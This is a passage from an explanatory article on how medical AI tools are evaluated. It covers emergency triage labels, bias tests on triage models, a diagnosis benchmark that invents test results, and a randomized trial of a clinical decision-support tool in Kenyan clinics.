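The staged review should catch common mistakes quickly, but it is much less likely to catch rare ones, such as prescribing acne cream for a rash that is really something more serious. If the AI makes a serious error in 1 patient in 1,000, the chance that at least one patient is affected is about 10% in the first 100 patients and 39% in the first 500. Finding no serious errors in 500 patients would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 in 1,000.

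The weekly sample may catch few serious errors. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week and a physician checks 20 at random. The AI would make a serious error about once every five weeks, and the physician would see one about once every 50 weeks, nearly as long as the pilot lasts. The company could find more errors with the same effort by mostly checking patients with warning signs, such as an unusual medical history. It should still choose some at random, because nobody can list every danger in advance.

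The physicians who approve the first 100 prescriptions see the AI's recommendation, which can change their decision, as it did for bail judges in Kentucky. The test would be stronger if some physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. Nolla could also ask every patient a couple of months later whether the acne had improved and whether the drug had caused problems. This check suits skin conditions better than most, because patients can see the result themselves.

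### Triage labels

Emergency departments use triage to decide who needs care first. In the United States, nurses often use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). Because every patient gets a level, researchers have a complete set of labels for testing a model.

In an early test, described in HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024), Williams and colleagues gave a language model 10,000 pairs of emergency visits and asked which patient was more urgent. They scored its answers against the severity level staff had recorded. The model did about as well as a physician who reviewed a sample of the pairs. This shows that it could reconstruct the staff's judgment from their notes, which is useful only to the extent that the judgment was right.

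*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million visits in which triage staff assigned the wrong urgency level to about a third of the patients who belonged in the two most urgent levels. Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be given too low a level. A model trained and tested on the levels staff assigned would reproduce any consistent errors in them.

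Hospital admission is also a human decision, although it may look like a more objective label. Doctors sometimes admit a patient who isn't very ill because nobody can look after them at home, or send someone home because the hospital has no free beds. A model that predicts admission can help a hospital plan its beds, but it doesn't necessarily identify the patients in the most danger.

Deterioration, such as a cardiac arrest or a sudden need for a ventilator, is a patient outcome, but treatment can prevent it, so it isn't a clean measure of how urgent the patient's condition was. Suppose 100 people arrive with equally dangerous infections. The nurse recognizes the infection in 80 of them, who get antibiotics immediately, and 8 of those deteriorate (10%). The other 20 have less obvious symptoms and wait for hours, and 12 of those deteriorate (60%).

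A model trained on these outcomes would learn that the obvious cases are relatively safe, much as a hotline model can underestimate the risk in families that services have helped. It would also score better in testing than another model that correctly labeled all 80 patients urgent, because 72 of them got better. Testers can reduce the problem by recording how quickly each patient was treated and comparing patients who waited for similar times, although this assumes that the notes record why some waited longer.

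### The 2026 triage evidence

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage published from 2010 to 2025, many of which used other kinds of machine learning instead of language models. They pooled four studies that predicted critical care or deterioration in adult emergency patients. The average AUROC was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). The studies differed a lot, so the AUROC in a new hospital could plausibly range from 0.803 to 0.922.

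Four studies compared AI with conventional triage on the same patients, and the AI's AUROC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120. The researchers didn't pool the studies of hospital admission because their results varied too much. Even the outcomes in the pooled studies partly reflect human decisions, since a patient usually gets critical care only if a doctor asks for it and a bed is available.

Ashour and El-Banna warn that a high AUROC doesn't establish that AI makes better decisions at the cutoffs hospitals use, or that patients benefit. In an illustration based on assumed disease rates and cutoffs, they estimate that AI triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients. If the low estimates occur together, as do the high ones, each extra critical illness found would come with three or four more false alarms. Whether that is a good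 trade depends partly on who waits longer as a result, which AUROC doesn't measure.

A hospital can learn more about whether a tool helps by testing it in use. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses with an AI tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. The shorter times are a direct benefit. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a warning from the tool may make doctors more likely to send a patient to intensive care. The warning would then help cause the outcome used to judge the tool's accuracy, although this is less harmful than the same effect after cardiac arrest.

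### Changing one detail in a patient's record

In *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, Jarrett and colleagues (2026) studied bias using patients' later deterioration as the standard. They used emergency department records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to pair patients who seemed equally sick on arrival, where only one in each pair later got worse. They then asked three open-source language models which patient should go first. Given only neutral clinical facts, all three models did much better than chance at choosing the patient who later deteriorated.

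The researchers next added a single detail to that patient's summary and checked whether the model changed its choice. They tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department reversed a correct choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

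These reversals count as errors because they are judged against outcomes. Human staff also tend to take frequent visitors less seriously, so a test that treated the staff's priorities as the correct answers might have counted some of the reversals as improvements.

However, the researchers added the detail only to the patient who later deteriorated, so any fact that lowers a model's estimate of risk will appear harmful, even if it is informative. Frequent visitors might be less likely to deteriorate than other patients who look equally sick. To find out whether the models overreact, researchers would also need to add the detail to the patient who stayed well, for whom a lower priority would be correct, and compare the two effects.

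The study's comparison of wording partly avoids this objection. Stigmatizing phrases caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful reversals than neutral versions. But some pairs differ in medical facts as well as tone. One example in UT Southwestern Medical Center's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) compares "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today." If anything, the second should make an infection or overdose more likely, so it is worrying if a model responds by moving the patient down the queue.

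Results varied widely between models, and choosing between two patients is simpler than ranking everyone in a full waiting room. A hospital would need to repeat the test with its own patients and the model it planned to use.

### Diagnosis with invented test results

Published case reports offer a different standard, because doctors have already confirmed the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The AI or physician starts with a short description, asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A diagnosis counts as correct if it matches the published one, and the study also adds up the cost of the tests ordered.

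Microsoft's MAI-DxO system coordinates a language model's questions, test orders and reasoning. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians, and at lower cost. Its best results used OpenAI's o3 model. The physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, so the comparison exaggerates the gap that would exist in a hospital. MAI-DxO also raised the accuracy of language models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points, which is better evidence that the method helps.

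The published cases all have a confirmed diagnosis, but they still have a selective labels problem because they contain results only for the tests that the original doctors ordered. If the AI asks for a different test, the true result doesn't exist.

The researchers used another language model, which they call the Gatekeeper, to answer questions. It has the full case and reveals a finding only when asked. When someone orders a test that the case report doesn't describe, the Gatekeeper makes up a result consistent with the case. If it replied that no result was available, the AI would learn that the original doctors hadn't thought the test worth doing, which is a clue about the diagnosis.

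Making up test results is a form of imputation, and it may make tests look more reliable than they are. Suppose 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a rare disease, and a real test detects it in 80% of those who have it but gives a false alarm in 10% of those who don't. Of every 100 patients, 8 are true positives and 9 are false positives, so a patient who tests positive has a 47% chance of having the disease. But if made-up results always fit the published diagnosis, every patient who tests positive has the disease. An AI that orders unusual tests would then get clearer answers than it could in a hospital.

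The Gatekeeper might also err in the other direction, reporting a normal result because the case report mentions nothing abnormal, when the real test would have revealed the disease. This would penalize an AI for finding a quicker route to the diagnosis than the original doctors did. The direction of the overall bias is therefore unclear.

Researchers could check whether invented test results affect the AI's scores by separately scoring the runs in which every result came from the original report. But those runs would be unusual, because the AI would have ordered only tests that the original doctors also ordered. Judging a loan model only on applicants whom the loan officer accepted has the same problem. A better check would be to hide the result of a test the doctors did order, have the Gatekeeper invent one, and compare the two. If the invented results are wrong in a consistent direction,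 researchers could estimate how much this affects the scores.

The benchmark's cases come from journals, which publish difficult cases that doctors eventually solved. It therefore contains few patients with nothing seriously wrong and none whose illness nobody could explain, so it can't measure how often the AI would diagnose a rare disease in a healthy person. The high score shows that the AI is very good at solving difficult cases, but a clinic would also need to know how often it raises false alarms. An emergency room would need the same information about a model trained only on patients whose doctors suspected heart disease.

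### A live assistant in Kenyan clinics

Expert ratings are another common standard. OpenAI's HealthBench scores a model's answers against criteria written by physicians. OpenAI reports that its models' scores doubled between GPT-4o and o3, but it also describes a gap between what models can do and how people use them in practice. It studied that gap with Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi.

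Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and treats patients independently. A tool called AI Consult reads the officer's notes during the visit and warns the officer if it detects a possible mistake. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda, OpenAI and the county government, compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool, according to Devex.

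However, those physicians rated the records, which the tool directly affects. If two officers treat a child the same way but only one writes down the child's temperature and breathing rate, a reviewer may think the other gave worse care. Some of the reduction in errors could therefore come from fuller notes.

A later randomized trial also measured patients' outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The tool used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the trial was one of the first randomized trials to test whether generative AI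 improves patients' outcomes.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. The table compares it with other measures. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio of 1 means the tool made no difference.

| Measure | Odds ratio with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rated the recorded diagnosis appropriate | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
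| Experts rated the treatment plan appropriate | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Officer used antibiotics correctly for fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| Officer newly diagnosed high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Patient died or went to the hospital | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

The experts clearly preferred the records of officers who had the tool. The other measures show no clear effect, though an odds ratio of 0.77 for treatment failure would be a worthwhile benefit if real.

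The raw failure rate was higher with the tool (2.2%) than without it (2.0%). The difference arises partly because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with the tool, while at another only 90 of 675 did. If clinics with sicker patients had more officers with the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse. The odds ratio adjusts for the clinic and the officer. On that basis, the researchers estimate that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could be anywhere from 13 fewer failures to 1 more.

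Even in this trial, some outcomes are missing because the researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. That is a small share of the more than 9,000 patients, but it is large compared with the roughly 100 treatment failures in each group. If treatment had failed for all the missing patients in the AI group and none in the other, the raw failure rates would be 3.4% and 2.0%. In the opposite case, they would be 2.1% and 2.6%. Neither extreme is likely, but the imbalance adds some uncertainty that the confidence interval doesn't include.

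### Why better ratings didn't bring clearly better outcomes

The experts examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate. The officers fully followed 19.5% of the warnings, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The experts judged only 28.4% of the officers' responses to be justified.

Patients might have done better if officers had followed the tool more closely, but that conclusion again relies on the experts' judgment. The experts' judgment and the model's advice may both reflect a textbook idea of good care that matters less in a clinic where most patients have minor infections and recover anyway. The results for antibiotics and blood pressure also suggest that the tool changed what officers wrote more than what they did, although few patients had these conditions and the estimates are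 imprecise.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, researchers would need about 10,800 patients in each group, and more because each officer treats many of them. Agweyu and colleagues had about 4,700. For rare events such as deaths, they estimate that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients.

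Some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer named Njeri who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with prompting a referral to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says that without the warning, the child would have gone home. If the child had then seemed fine two weeks later, the trial would have counted the visit as a success. One story can't establish how often this happens, but it shows how a short follow-up can miss a serious error that an expert reviewer would catch.

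GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might give better advice. The effect would still be hard to measure, because most patients would recover whatever the officer did.

A more efficient trial would focus on the visits where the tool disagrees with the officer. The software could check every visit but show its serious warnings in only half of the visits that trigger one, chosen at random. Suppose that warnings occur in 10% of visits, and that seeing them reduces treatment failure in those visits from 10% to 5%. Across all visits, this is the same fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. But researchers would need only about 430 patients with warnings in each group, or some 8,600 visits in total instead of 21,600. They could then follow those 860 patients for months, which might be long enough to find out whether a missed heart defect had done harm.
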